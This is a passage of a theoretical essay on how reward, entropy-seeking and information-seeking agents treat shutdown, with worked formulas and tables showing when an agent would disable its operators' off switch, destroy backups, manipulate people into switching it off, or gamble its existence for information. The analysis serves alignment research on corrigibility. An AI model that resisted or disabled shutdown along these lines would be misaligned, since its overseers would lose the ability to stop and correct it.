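The agent may become able to end itself before or after it becomes dangerous. If ending itself is easy, it will do so before it has been of any use, and if it is hard, the agent may first acquire abilities that threaten people. The agent might also fake its rewards, as Ring and Orseau expect a reward agent with a delusion box to do. If rewards range from −1 to 0, it could then give itself 0 at every step, which is as good as death, and it would lose its incentive to end itself. The designer could preserve that incentive by keeping the highest possible reward below 0, so that even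 a perfect fake would be worse than death.

Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent "will pose a safety risk in itself" and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. This is partly because death is worth 0 in their model however it comes about. Unless the rewards account for harm to others, the agent has no reason to prefer pressing a button to wrecking the building that houses it, and it would prefer to wreck the building if that killed it one step sooner. An agent that expected its operators to restart it from a backup would also have a reason to destroy the backup, since a restart would bring more negative rewards.

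Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, developed a more detailed proposal of this kind. They want to build AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and to put obstacles in the way so that the systems do useful work first. For example, operators who worry that an AI might learn to hack could lock its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code, and offer to open the safe in return for completed tasks. If the AI did learn to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off. The designers would choose which ability triggers the shutdown, which partly solves the problem of timing.

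Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving the AI a large reward in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. They recognise that the AI might come to care about pressing the button rather than shutting down, and disable the mechanism so that it could press the button and keep running. They mention a possible solution, the negative rewards in Martin and colleagues' model. A disconnected button would be useless to that model's agent, because only the end of its percepts would stop the negative rewards.

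Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent that wants to be shut down will manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI meant to make cute pictures of animals that makes disturbing ones so that someone will turn it off. They reply that operators could learn from such a failure and change the arrangement, for instance by responding to bad behaviour with a "slow shutdown" that leaves the AI running with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. Doing its work would then be a better way for the AI to achieve its goal.

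The reply is persuasive in the case of disturbing pictures, but it depends on the first failure being harmless enough to learn from. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy a large part of the population along with itself, and that an AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure no copy was left running. They also accept that a shutdown-seeking AI might resist having its shutdown goal removed, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. Such an AI would not be corrigible even though it wants to be shut down, since it would still oppose some of its operators' corrections.

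## An information-seeking agent with an off switch

Whether a reward agent seeks or avoids death depends on the sign of its rewards, which its designer can choose. The designer of an information-seeking agent has no such choice, because expected information gain is never negative. The proof by Martin and colleagues that a reward agent with non-negative rewards avoids certain death therefore applies to an information-seeking agent with few changes. The agent avoids certain shutdown as long as it expects to learn something by staying on. What it will give up to stay on and what risks it will take depend on how much it still expects to learn.

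### Why the agent avoids certain shutdown

An information seeker has to plan ahead, since an action that teaches it nothing now may lead to an experiment that teaches it a lot. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how to do this. If the agent has τ steps left, the value of an action is the information it expects to gain at once plus the information it expects to gain afterwards:

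$$V_\tau(h,a)=\mathrm{IG}(h,a)+\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\max_{a'}V_{\tau-1}(h',a')$$

Here *h′* is the history *h* extended by the action *a* and the percept *e*. With only one step left, the second term disappears. The agent starts from the last step and works backwards, picking the best action for every possible history. Sun and colleagues prove that no other policy has a higher expected total.

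The formula looks like a reward agent's, with information gain in place of reward. However, Sun and colleagues point out that rewards always add up, while information gains add up only in expectation. Suppose an agent starts out 50% sure of a hypothesis and becomes 90% sure, a gain of 0.53 bits. Surprising evidence then takes it back to 50%. This counts as a further gain of 0.74 bits, but the agent's beliefs are back where they started, so their divergence from the original prior is zero. In a simulation with 1,000 random samples, the sum of the individual gains rose steadily while the divergence from the prior went up and down.

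An agent scored on its divergence from the prior expects to do better by continuing than by being shut down, even though the next percept could lower its score. Suppose it began at 50% on a hypothesis and is now at 90%, a divergence of 0.53 bits. If the next percept will make it certain of the hypothesis with probability 0.8 and return it to 50% with probability 0.2, the divergence will be 1 bit or 0 bits, which averages 0.8 bits. Sun and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected divergence after further percepts equals the present divergence plus the expected further gain.

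Suppose one of the agent's actions leads to certain shutdown, and the agent knows this. A death percept then arrives at every later step, as in one of Martin and colleagues' two models. The following argument is derived from these published definitions rather than quoted from a published proof.

1. The expected information gain of any action is an average of Kullback-Leibler divergences, so it is zero or more. The value of every action is a sum of such gains, so it is also zero or more.
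2. After certain shutdown, every hypothesis that the agent still holds predicts the death percept with probability 1, and so does the mixture. The logarithm in the formula for information gain is then log 1 = 0 at every step, so shutdown has a value of 0.
3. If some other action has a positive expected gain, or may lead to one within the planning horizon, its value is greater than 0.
4. The agent chooses the action with the highest value, so it does not choose shutdown.

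If no action can teach the agent anything, every action has a value of 0 and the agent is indifferent to shutdown. Its choice then depends on how its designers told it to break ties. Ring and Orseau break them "lexicographically", which means the agent takes whichever tied action comes first in a fixed order. Under this rule, an agent with nothing left to learn would switch itself off if "shut down" came first in that order.

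Martin and colleagues' theorem leaves out the corresponding case for reward agents. The case matters more for an information seeker, which can reach it just by succeeding at its task.

An agent can have nothing left to learn and still not know everything. An action's expected information gain is zero when all the remaining hypotheses predict the same result, even if they disagree about the world. Sun and colleagues give the example of an unknown number that affects the agent's observations only through its sign. Once the agent knows the sign, it can learn nothing more about the number, although it may have no idea how large it is. An information seeker has no reason to stay on to pursue a question that none of its actions can help answer.

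Martin and colleagues' reward agent knows the true environment. An information seeker with that knowledge would be indifferent to shutdown from the start, so the derivation has to use the agent's own forecast, ξ, in place of the true environment. The agent therefore avoids shutdown because of what it expects to learn, whether or not it would actually learn it.

### What the papers on knowledge seekers say about survival

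The result for certain shutdown agrees with Orseau et al.'s finding that the information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, since an endlessly repeated death percept is such a trap. They designed the agent, KL-KSA, to work with any countable set of hypotheses about a random environment and any prior, although they concentrate on the universal case.

They also show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. This helps answer an objection to the avoidance result, that a curious agent should want to find out what happens when it presses its own off switch. If pressing the switch is certain to shut the agent down, it will observe nothing informative afterwards, so the experiment is worthless to it. It may still be able to learn what the switch does in other ways, such as by examining the wiring or watching someone switch off a similar machine.

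Ring and Orseau address survival most directly, writing that their knowledge seeker "also tries to survive" so that it can keep maximising its utility. They were writing about the square agent and the replacement of its code, so their statement does not automatically apply to an information seeker with an off switch. However, both agents value survival only as a means to learn more.

Orseau's papers on knowledge seekers start from a different concern, that reward agents depend on a teacher. Orseau does not mention survival in the abstract of the 2011 paper, and the 2014 journal version opens with the same objection to teachers. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) cover the general theory behind all of these agents, including Bayesian mixtures and sequential decisions, in their textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

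An agent that avoids pressing its own off switch will not necessarily interfere with a switch that other people control. Interfering takes time that the agent could spend learning, and the operators may never press the switch. Whether the agent interferes depends on how much information it expects to lose by spending that time, compared with how much it expects to lose by leaving the switch alone.

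### Eight unknown bits and ten steps

Suppose an agent has 10 steps left and its environment contains 8 unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can read one bit per step. Its operators will press an off switch just before step 3 with probability 1/2, unless the agent has used one of the first two steps to disable it. The agent knows everything about this arrangement except the values of the bits.

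If the agent leaves the switch alone, it reads 2 bits in the first two steps. With probability 1/2 it then stays on and reads the other 6, so it expects to learn

$$2+\tfrac12\times 6=5\ \text{bits}$$

If the agent disables the switch, it uses one step and has 9 left, which is enough to read all 8 bits. That is 3 more bits than it expects to learn if it leaves the switch alone, so it will disable the switch.

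The formula for information gain gives the same result. At step 3, every hypothesis assigns probability 1/2 to the death percept and 1/2 to the value it predicts for the next bit. The mixture also assigns 1/2 to the death percept, but it assigns 1/4 to each value of the bit. The death percept contributes 1/2 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the reading contributes 1/2 × log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1/2 bit. The agent learns nothing from the shutdown itself because all of its hypotheses assign it the same probability. If those probabilities differed, for instance because some hypotheses predicted that the switch doesn't work, then surviving a press would be informative.

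The agent's preference disappears if there are only 2 unknown bits. It can read both before the operators have a chance to press the switch, so it gets 2 bits whether or not it disables the switch first. It might still disable the switch, but it has no incentive to.

### When the agent disables the switch

Let *p* be the probability that the operators will press the switch, *R* the number of bits the agent would learn after that moment if it stayed on, and *c* the number of bits it gives up by taking the time to disable the switch. If disabling always works, the agent will do it when

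$$p\,R>c$$

The left side is the information the agent expects to lose to shutdown. In the first example it is 1/2 × 6 = 3 bits, while *c* is 0 because the agent has two steps to spare. With only 2 unknown bits, both sides are 0.

The next table shows how the agent's choice changes with its lifetime and the timing of the press. In every case there are 8 unknown bits, and the operators press the switch with probability 1/2 unless the agent has disabled it.

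| Lifetime in steps | Possible press | Bits if it leaves the switch alone | Bits if it disables the switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Before step 3 | 5 | 8 | Disable |
| 8 | Before step 3 | 5 | 7 | Disable |
| 5 | Before step 3 | 3.5 | 4 | Disable |
| 4 | Before step 3 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 3 | Before step 3 | 2.5 | 2 | Leave alone |
| 10 | Before step 2 | 4.5 | 8 | Disable |
| 10 | Before step 6 | 6.5 | 8 | Disable |
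| 10 | Before step 9 | 8 | 8 | Either |

A shorter lifetime weakens the incentive to disable the switch in two ways. The agent has less left to learn after the press, and it has no spare steps in which to disable the switch. With 8 steps for 8 bits, disabling the switch is still worthwhile, because the agent gives up 1 bit to avoid an expected loss of 3. With 3 steps, it is not, because the agent would give up 1 bit to avoid an expected loss of only half a bit. A later press also weakens the incentive, which disappears once the agent has time to read everything beforehand.

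Spare time can make an information seeker more likely than a reward agent to disable the switch. Suppose a reward agent also has 10 steps, and gets a reward of 1 for each step it works but nothing for a step it spends on the switch. If the probability of a press is only 1/10, it expects 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 units of reward if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it, so it leaves the switch alone. The information seeker with 8 unknown bits expects 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4 bits if it leaves the switch alone and 8 if it disables it, so it disables the switch. It has less to lose from a press than the reward agent, but it can disable the switch in a step it doesn't need for learning.

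With a probability of 1/2 and only 2 unknown bits, the comparison reverses. The reward agent expects 6 units if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it, which gives it a strong incentive to disable the switch, while the information seeker is indifferent. They differ because the reward agent can keep earning the same reward after the information seeker has learned both bits and has nothing left to learn. If the environment contained 10 unknown bits, enough for every step, the two agents would face the same calculation and make the same choice.

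So far, the operators have had only one chance to press the switch. Sun and colleagues consider an agent that may be forced to leave its environment after any step, with probability 1 − γ. They use this to justify giving less weight to later information, but it also describes operators who might press the switch after any step. Suppose the probability is 1/10 per step and the agent has plenty of time to read its 8 bits. If it never touches the switch, it expects to learn 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷, or about 5.7 bits. If it reads one bit and then disables the switch, it expects 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 bits. An information seeker would therefore disable the switch before reading anything, since that gives it all 8 bits, provided the switch is disabled before the operators' first opportunity to press it.

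The incentive is weaker if the operators will turn the agent back on. In the original example, the agent would lose no information from a two-step pause, because it has two steps to spare, so it would be indifferent between accepting the pause and disabling the switch. A four-step pause would leave it only 6 of its 10 steps, so it would miss 2 bits. If the pause has a probability of 1/2, the expected loss is 1 bit, and the agent would disable the switch to avoid it.

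All these calculations assume that the agent looks ahead to the end of its lifetime, which is rarely practical. Sun and colleagues show that the computation needed for exact planning multiplies with every extra step. With two actions and two observations, an agent has to consider 4 combinations for one step and 4¹⁰, or more than a million, for ten. They conclude that real agents will have to approximate.

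An agent that looks only a few steps ahead may not notice that the switch is a threat. Leike and Hutter let the last step that counts depend on the current step, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does the same, so their definitions can describe an agent with a moving window. Suppose the agent in the first example always plans for two steps, the current one and the next. At step 1, the possible press is outside its window, so it reads a bit. At step 2, it expects 1.5 bits if it keeps reading and 1 bit if it disables the switch, so it reads another bit, and the operators can then switch it off.

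An agent that plans for four steps is indifferent at step 1 between reading a bit and disabling the switch, because both choices give it 3 bits. If it reads a bit, then at step 2 it expects 2.5 bits from leaving the switch alone and 3 from disabling it, so it disables the switch just in time. The other agent has the same objective but doesn't plan far enough ahead to resist shutdown.

### Risking death for information

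An information seeker avoids a shutdown that teaches it nothing, but it may accept a risk of death if it learns enough in return. Suppose an experiment has an expected gain of *g* bits and destroys the agent with probability *q* just after it has seen the result. If the agent survives, it can go on to learn another *R* bits. Sun and colleagues' formula for an agent that may have to leave gives the experiment a total value of *g* + (1 − *q*)*R*. If the agent skips the experiment, it will learn *R* bits. It will therefore take the risk when

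$$g>q\,R$$

Under this condition, the agent will accept more risk for the same amount of information when it has less left to learn elsewhere. If it still has 20 bits to learn elsewhere, it will run an experiment that reveals 1 bit only if the risk is below 1/20. If it has 6 bits left, it will accept any risk below 1/6.

The limit also depends on when the danger comes. If the agent would die before seeing the result, it gets nothing when it dies, and the total value falls to (1 − *q*)(*g* + *R*). With 1 bit to gain from the experiment and 6 bits elsewhere, it will accept a risk below 1/7 instead of 1/6. The limit changes too if the agent is short of time, because the experiment takes up a step that it could have used to learn something safely. With 7 steps left and 1 safe bit available at each, an experiment that reveals 3 bits gains only 2 more than a safe step. The agent weighs those 2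 bits against the risk of losing the 6 that would follow, so it will accept a risk below 1/3.

An agent with enough time does better by doing the safe experiments before the dangerous one. With 6 safe bits and a dangerous experiment worth 1 bit, doing the dangerous one first gives an expected 1 + (1 − *q*) × 6 bits, and doing it last gives 7. If several experiments are dangerous, the agent should start with the one that offers the most information per unit of risk, *g*/*q*. For example, one experiment might reveal 1 bit with a 1/10 risk of death, and another 3 bits with a 1/2 risk. Starting with the less dangerous one gives an expected 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 bits, compared with 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 for the other order.

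The agent may even accept certain destruction. For example, a probe orbiting a volcano might have 2 bits left to learn from orbit and 3 bits to learn by dropping into the crater before the heat destroys it. If it can do only one, it will drop into the crater. If it has time for both, it will finish in orbit first and then drop, learning 5 bits in total. This is consistent with the avoidance result, which applies to a shutdown that gives the agent no information on the way.

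Operators would therefore face different problems at different stages of the agent's life. Both the incentive to disable the switch, *pR*, and the expected loss from taking a risk, *qR*, grow with the amount the agent still expects to learn. Early on, the agent avoids risks to itself but has a strong incentive to resist shutdown. Near the end, it has little to lose from shutdown but will take great risks for a small amount of information. These risks may also affect people, but the agent's utility includes only the information it would lose itself.

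A survival agent would make none of these trades, and might permanently avoid an action that could delete its program, even for a single step. An information seeker would lose at most what it could have learned during the interruption, so it would try the action again if it expected to learn more than that from the result. This supports Ring and Orseau's claim that a knowledge seeker is not just a survival agent, although their claim was about the square agent.

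The exchange rate holds only if the agent knows how dangerous each experiment is, and a real learner often has to discover this while it explores. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares several intrinsic motivations (built-in drives to explore) in simulated agents learning in small grid worlds. None was best in every world. How well each one worked depended on whether the world contained fatal dangers, how random it was and what the agent had learned so far. The paper suggests that agents could explore safely and effectively by balancing the search for information with a drive to gain control over their surroundings. The information-seeking agent has no separate drive of this kind, so it will take precautions only against dangers that its hypotheses already include.

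## How the measure of knowledge changes the attitude to shutdown

The information seeker's aversion to shutdown comes from how it measures knowledge. Other knowledge seekers use different formulas, which can rank shutdown above or below every other action. Two agents can therefore agree on which experiments are best but disagree on whether to stay on.

The disagreement appears when missing probability represents the chance that the interaction ends. The formulas add up utility only over histories that reach the planning horizon, so a history that ends earlier adds nothing. Ending the interaction therefore has a value of zero unless the designer specifies another value.

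### The square agent's minus sign

Suppose an environment contains two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent has two steps, and at each step it can read a new bit or wait, which always returns the same blank percept. The prior probability of its history is 1/4 if it reads both bits, 1/2 if it reads one, and 1 if it only waits.

The square agent's utility is minus this probability, so it gets −1/4 for reading both bits, −1/2 for reading one and −1 for reading neither. It prefers to read both, as a knowledge seeker should. However, all three utilities are below zero, so the agent would rather end the interaction. Every full-length history that the prior allows has a probability above zero, and therefore a negative utility, so the agent would prefer to end the interaction however surprising the discoveries it could make by continuing.

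Adding 1 to the utility reverses this preference. The history with probability 1/4 is now worth 3/4, the one with probability 1/2 is worth 1/2, and waiting is worth 0. The differences between full-length histories don't change, so neither do the agent's choices between them. But ending is still worth 0, which is now worse than reading even one bit. Like a reward shift, the constant matters because the agent collects it only if it survives.

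Ring and Orseau did not need to choose between the two versions, because percepts keep arriving in their model after an agent's code has been replaced. Their formula, −ρ(*h*), falls outside the range of 0 to 1 that their general definition requires, while Everitt and colleagues' version, 1 − ρ(*h*), falls inside it. Wyeth and Hutter allow histories to end, and they count the square agent among the cases that their generalised AIXI covers. But their definition requires non-negative utilities, so it too fits only the shifted version. None of these papers discusses how adding the constant 1 changes the agent's attitude to ending.

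The shifted square agent avoids ending, but it is not equivalent to an information seeker. An information seeker that has read both bits has nothing to lose from shutdown. The shifted square agent gets its utility only at the horizon, so after reading both bits it still expects 3/4 if it keeps waiting and 0 if the interaction ends first. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even when it has nothing left to learn.

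It is also much more cautious than an information seeker. Ten random bits have a prior probability of about one in a thousand, and twenty have about one in a million, so the shifted utilities are roughly 0.999 and 0.999999. Suppose the agent can have ten bits for certain, or twenty with a 1% risk that the interaction ends before it sees any of them. The second option is worth about 0.99, which is less than 0.999, so the agent takes the ten bits. An information seeker would take the risk, because it would expect 19.8 bits instead of 10.

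### Entropy seekers and the surprise of surviving

The entropy-seeking agent replaces the probability with its logarithm. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* defines the square agent's utility as −ξ(*h*) and the entropy seeker's as −log ξ(*h*). In the example with two hidden bits, the entropy seeker gets 2 for reading both, 1 for reading one and 0 for waiting. Its utility is never negative, because a probability is never above 1, so it would never prefer certain shutdown to another action.

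It may still prefer a risk of ending to safety. For a single step, its expected utility is

$$V_H(a)=-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid a)\,\log_2\xi(e\mid a)$$

Missing probability lowers ξ for the percepts that can arrive, which makes each of them more surprising and so more valuable when it does arrive. Leike and Hutter illustrate the problem in their Example 10. The agent has one step left and considers two environments equally likely. It can take one of two actions:

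- Action α returns percept 0 in one environment and percept 1 in the other. In both, the percept arrives with a probability of only 0.1, and otherwise the interaction ends.
- Action β returns percept 0 in both environments. The percept arrives with probability 0.5, and otherwise the interaction ends.

The agent can learn which environment it is in only by choosing α. The mixture assigns a probability of 0.05 to each percept after α, so the value of α is 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or about 0.432. After β, it assigns 0.5 to percept 0, so the value of β is 0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) = 0.5. The entropy seeker chooses β because its value is higher, and so learns nothing about its environment.

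Leike and Hutter attribute this to the agent mistakenly counting the entropy from a possible early end as knowledge. After β, the agent already knows what the percept will be if one arrives, so it is uncertain only about whether one will arrive.

Their calculation extends easily to other cases. Let *s* be the probability that the agent survives the step, and *H* the entropy of the percept if it does. The entropy seeker's value is then

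$$V_H=s\,H+s\,\log_2\frac1s$$

The first term is the entropy the agent expects from the percept's content. The second is a bonus for having survived, which is zero if survival is certain or impossible. The values below come from this formula, except the two in bold, which come from Leike and Hutter's example.

| Chance of survival | One possible percept | Two equally likely percepts | Four equally likely percepts |
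|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | **0.432** | 0.53 |
| 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | **0.5** | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 1.04 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If only one percept is possible, an entropy-seeking agent most prefers a survival chance of 1/*e*, or about 0.37. It values this chance at 0.53 bits and certain survival at 0. The agent would therefore accept a 63% risk of being shut down, solely because surviving would then be surprising.

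With two equally likely percepts, the agent's preferred chance of survival rises to about 0.74. With three or more, it prefers certain survival. The attraction to danger disappears once *H* reaches log₂ *e*, or about 1.44 bits. An entropy seeker with plenty of surprises ahead would therefore protect itself, but it could start to risk its existence when its world became predictable. An information seeker in the same position would be indifferent to shutdown and would see no value in taking that risk.

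In Example 10, the bonus happens to favour the less dangerous action. The entropy seeker would choose α if α's survival chance were only slightly higher, above 1/8 instead of 1/10. If the agent could also take a safe action with a known result, it would still choose β, because the safe action would be worth 0.

### Normalising the probabilities

Leike and Hutter's remedy is to rescale the mixture before calculating the entropy. Their definition of the entropy seeker's value (Definition 7) uses this normalised mixture from the outset, and Example 10 shows what goes wrong without it. For a single step, the normalised probability of a percept is

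$$\xi_{\mathrm{norm}}(e\mid a)=\frac{\xi(e\mid a)}{\sum_{e'}\xi(e'\mid a)}$$

After α, each percept now has a probability of 0.05/0.1 = 1/2, so α is worth 1 bit. After β, percept 0 has a probability of 0.5/0.5 = 1, so β is worth 0 bits. The agent therefore chooses α, the informative action.

Normalisation has few drawbacks for a learner that only makes predictions. Leike and Hutter point out that it preserves the ratio between the probabilities of different percepts, and that the normalised prior predicts just as well as the original because it never assigns a lower probability to any sequence. The normalised prior is also limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge on the right value.

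Another way to deal with sequences that end is to remove every program that produces only a finite output. Multiplying the result by a constant is then enough to make its probabilities add up to one. However, for some choices of the universal computer that runs the programs, the result is provably not limit computable, which means that no ordinary program could reliably approximate it.

Normalisation has a more serious drawback for an agent that has to act, because it makes the agent plan as if it could not die. The survival chances of 0.1 and 0.5 cancel out, so α would be worth 1 bit even if the agent had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving it.

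Suppose the normalised agent can choose between α and a safe observation with an entropy of 0.9 bits. It chooses α, because 1 is greater than 0.9, although α has a 90% risk of ending the interaction before any percept arrives. Without normalisation, α would be worth 0.432 bits and the agent would choose the safe observation. Normalisation, the remedy for Example 10, therefore causes a mistake that the original agent would not have made.

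The error grows over several steps. If ten actions in a row each revealed a new bit with the same 90% risk, the normalised agent would expect to learn 10 bits, but it would have one chance in a thousand of receiving even the first three.

The agent can also plan without regard to how dangerous it believes an action is. Wyeth and Hutter explain that normalisation, roughly, drops any hypothesis that makes no prediction and reweights the rest. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a wire is live and that touching it would end the interaction. If the wire is dead, touching it will return one of two equally likely percepts. Only the hypothesis that the wire is dead predicts any percept, so the normalised forecast relies on that hypothesis alone. The agent therefore values touching the wire at 1 bit, as it would if it were sure the wire was dead.

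Normalisation can also remove the incentive to resist shutdown. In the off-switch example with 8 steps and 8 unknown bits, an agent that represented shutdown as a death percept disabled the switch, because it expected to learn 7 bits if it did and 5 if it did not. If the agent instead represents shutdown as missing probability and normalises, it ignores the chance that the switch will be pressed. It then leaves the switch alone, because it expects to learn 8 bits that way and still only 7 by disabling it.

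The agent has only stopped taking the press into account, so although an operator might welcome this result, the agent would be equally careless about a fire or a fall that destroyed it. Normalisation also has no effect on an explicit death percept, which already has its share of the probability. Two agents with the same goal and the same estimate of the danger can therefore behave in opposite ways if one represents its end as a percept and the other as missing probability.

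*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an alternative to normalisation called the "canonical completion". This method constructs a full probability measure from random sequences that may be finite, so the model still includes the possibility that a sequence ends.

### A mismatch in the information seeker's formula

An information seeker should not need the remedy, because its value compares each hypothesis with the mixture. If all hypotheses give an action the same chance of survival, that chance cancels out inside the logarithm and only scales the expected gain. In Example 10, each hypothesis assigns probability 0.1 to its own percept after α, and the mixture assigns that percept 0.05. The ratio is 2, so the agent gains 1 bit if the percept arrives, and the expected gain is 0.1 bits. After β, the hypotheses and the mixture agree, so the gain is 0.

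Leike and Hutter's definition of the information-seeking value (Definition 8) gives different numbers. For the first step it reduces to

$$V_I(a)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e\mid a)}{\xi_{\mathrm{norm}}(e\mid a)}$$

The mixture in the denominator is normalised, but the hypothesis in the numerator is not. Leike and Hutter do not apply this definition to Example 10, but the calculation is short:

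$$V_I(\alpha)=2\times\tfrac12\times0.1\times\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx-0.23$$

$$V_I(\beta)=2\times\tfrac12\times0.5\times\log_2\frac{0.5}{1}=-0.5$$

The agent still prefers α to β, so it explores correctly. But α and β both have negative values, and an action certain to end the interaction would be worth 0, because no percept would contribute to the sum. Under this definition, an information seeker with these three options would shut itself down.

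The mismatch works like the entropy seeker's survival bonus with its sign reversed. If every hypothesis gives the agent the same chance *s* of surviving, and *g* is the information it gains if it does, Definition 8 gives

$$V_I=s\,g-s\,\log_2\frac1s$$

A risky action is therefore better than one that is certain to end the agent only if *g* exceeds log₂(1/*s*). An experiment that reveals 1 bit needs a survival chance above 1/2, and one that reveals 3 bits needs a chance above 1/8. α has a survival chance of 1/10, so the agent would have to gain more than 3.3 bits. If all the terms were unnormalised, any positive gain would be enough.

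This seems to be an unintended side effect of the notation. Leike and Hutter introduce the definition to study how hard the agent's policy is to compute, and they do not discuss negative values. They take the definition from Orseau et al., who find that the information seeker avoids inescapable traps. That finding seems to conflict with the definition, but the conflict disappears if every environment is certain to return a percept. In that case *s* is 1, the extra term is 0, and the formula gives the ordinary expected information gain, which is never negative.

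Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the mismatch by assuming that the mixture is a proper measure, with no missing probability. This makes the definition consistent, but missing probability can then no longer represent death.

### The same choice under different measures

The next table applies each measure to Example 10, with an added action that is certain to end the interaction. Leike and Hutter give the two values for unnormalised entropy, and the others are calculated from the definitions above.

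| What the agent maximises | α | β | Certain ending | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square utility, −ρ(*h*) | −0.005 | −0.25 | 0 | Ending, α, β |
| Square utility plus 1 | 0.095 | 0.25 | 0 | β, α, ending |
| Entropy, unnormalised | 0.432 | 0.5 | 0 | β, α, ending |
| Entropy, normalised | 1 | 0 | Undefined | α, β |
| Information, Definition 8 | −0.23 | −0.5 | 0 | Ending, α, β |
| Information, unnormalised | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | α, then β or ending |

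If an action is certain to end the agent, its normalised entropy is undefined because the formula divides by the total probability of all percepts, which is zero. This cannot happen to an agent with a universal prior, since its mixture gives every percept at least a small probability. Such an agent would judge even an action that is almost certain to end it entirely by the percepts that might follow.

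Adding 1 to the square agent's utility reverses its order of preference. The original version prefers α to β only because α is more likely to end the interaction. If α were safe, its value would fall from −0.005 to −0.5, and the agent would choose β, a risky action that teaches it nothing. The shifted version would then prefer α, by 0.5 to 0.25. Adding a constant doesn't affect the choice between full-length histories, but this rule is little help when the available actions carry different risks of ending the interaction.

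Even two formulas for information gain can give different values. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of universal agents, uses the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs instead of the divergence between its old and new beliefs. The fall in entropy is negative when a percept leaves the agent less certain. Leike's thesis uses the same definition and notes that the expected fall in entropy equals the information-seeking value, but this relies on the assumption that no probability is missing.

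The two formulas can give different results. For example, suppose an agent is 90% sure that a machine is faulty. A faulty machine will end the interaction with probability 8/9 when the agent uses it, and a sound one never will. If the agent survives, it sees the same percept whether the machine is faulty or sound. The chance of surviving is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, and an agent that survives would consider the machine equally likely to be faulty or sound.

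Its beliefs would have moved by 0.74 bits, as measured by divergence, but their entropy would have risen by 0.53 bits. If shutdown is worth zero, using the machine is worth 0.2 × 0.74, or about 0.15 bits, to an agent that maximises the divergence, and about −0.11 bits to one that maximises the fall in entropy. The first agent would use the machine if it had nothing better to do, while the second would rather shut itself down than keep running and become less certain.

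## How to score a history that is cut short

An information seeker learns nothing after it has been shut down, but it may learn something from the shutdown itself. If it was unsure whether its off switch worked, being switched off would show that it did. How the designer represents the shutdown determines whether this counts as learning and how much credit the agent gets for what it learned before.

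### An agent that doubts its off switch

Suppose an agent thinks its off switch is equally likely to be live, so that pressing it ends the agent, or a dummy that only clicks. Martin and colleagues proved that, for a reward agent, silence and an endlessly repeated death percept are equivalent models of a live switch. They do not consider information seekers, so the figures below are worked out from the published definitions.

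If death is silence, the click is the only percept that can arrive. The dummy hypothesis gives it a probability of 1, the live hypothesis 0 and the mixture 1/2. The expected gain from pressing the switch is therefore

$$\tfrac12\times 1\times\log_2\frac{1}{1/2}=\tfrac12\ \text{bit}$$

If death is a percept that is scored like any other, the live hypothesis contributes another half bit in the same way, for a total of 1 bit. In this model the agent finds out which kind of switch it has even if it dies, whereas in the silent model it finds out only if it survives.

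The equivalence fails because the death percept has a reward of 0 in the proof for reward agents, whereas here the agent gains a full bit of information from the first death percept. A designer could restore the equivalence by setting the death percept's score to 0. The two totals would then match, because the ordinary percepts have the same probabilities in both models and provide the same amount of information.

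Martin and colleagues require the death percept to differ from every ordinary percept, but only "for technical reasons". The requirement matters for an information seeker because, if the death percept were another click, both hypotheses would predict a click and the agent would learn nothing when it pressed the switch.

Now suppose the agent can also learn *R* bits elsewhere, but must press the switch before learning them or not at all. It learns all *R* bits if it doesn't press, and has a 1/2 chance of surviving to learn them if it does. The silent model gives pressing a total value of 1/2 + *R*/2, so the agent presses when *R* is below 1. The death-percept model gives 1 + *R*/2, so it presses when *R* is below 2.

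The limits also depend on the probability *q* that the agent assigns to the switch working. Pressing the switch yields (1 − *q*) log₂(1/(1 − *q*)) bits in the silent model, and the death percept adds *q* log₂(1/*q*) bits.

| Chance that the switch works | Gain if death is silence | Agent presses if *R* is below | Gain with a death percept | Agent presses if *R* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.08 | 8.1 |
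| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | Never | 0 | Never |

In the silent model, an agent with more than about 1.44 bits left to learn will never take this gamble, however small the risk. Adding a death percept removes this limit. An agent that is 99% sure the switch is a dummy would then risk losing 8 bits to test it, partly because its own death would be so surprising.

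These limits disappear if the agent can put off the test. It does better to learn the *R* bits first and then press the switch, which gives it *R* + 1/2 bits in the silent model and *R* + 1 with a death percept. However large *R* is, an information seeker that is unsure whether its switch works will eventually press it, unless it can find out more safely.

The silent model describes a power cut better, because a machine without power receives no final percept. The death-percept model fits a machine that has time to register a warning light before it stops. The machine can't use what it learns from the light, but this doesn't affect the information seeker's score, which depends only on how its beliefs change.

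### Credit for what came before the end

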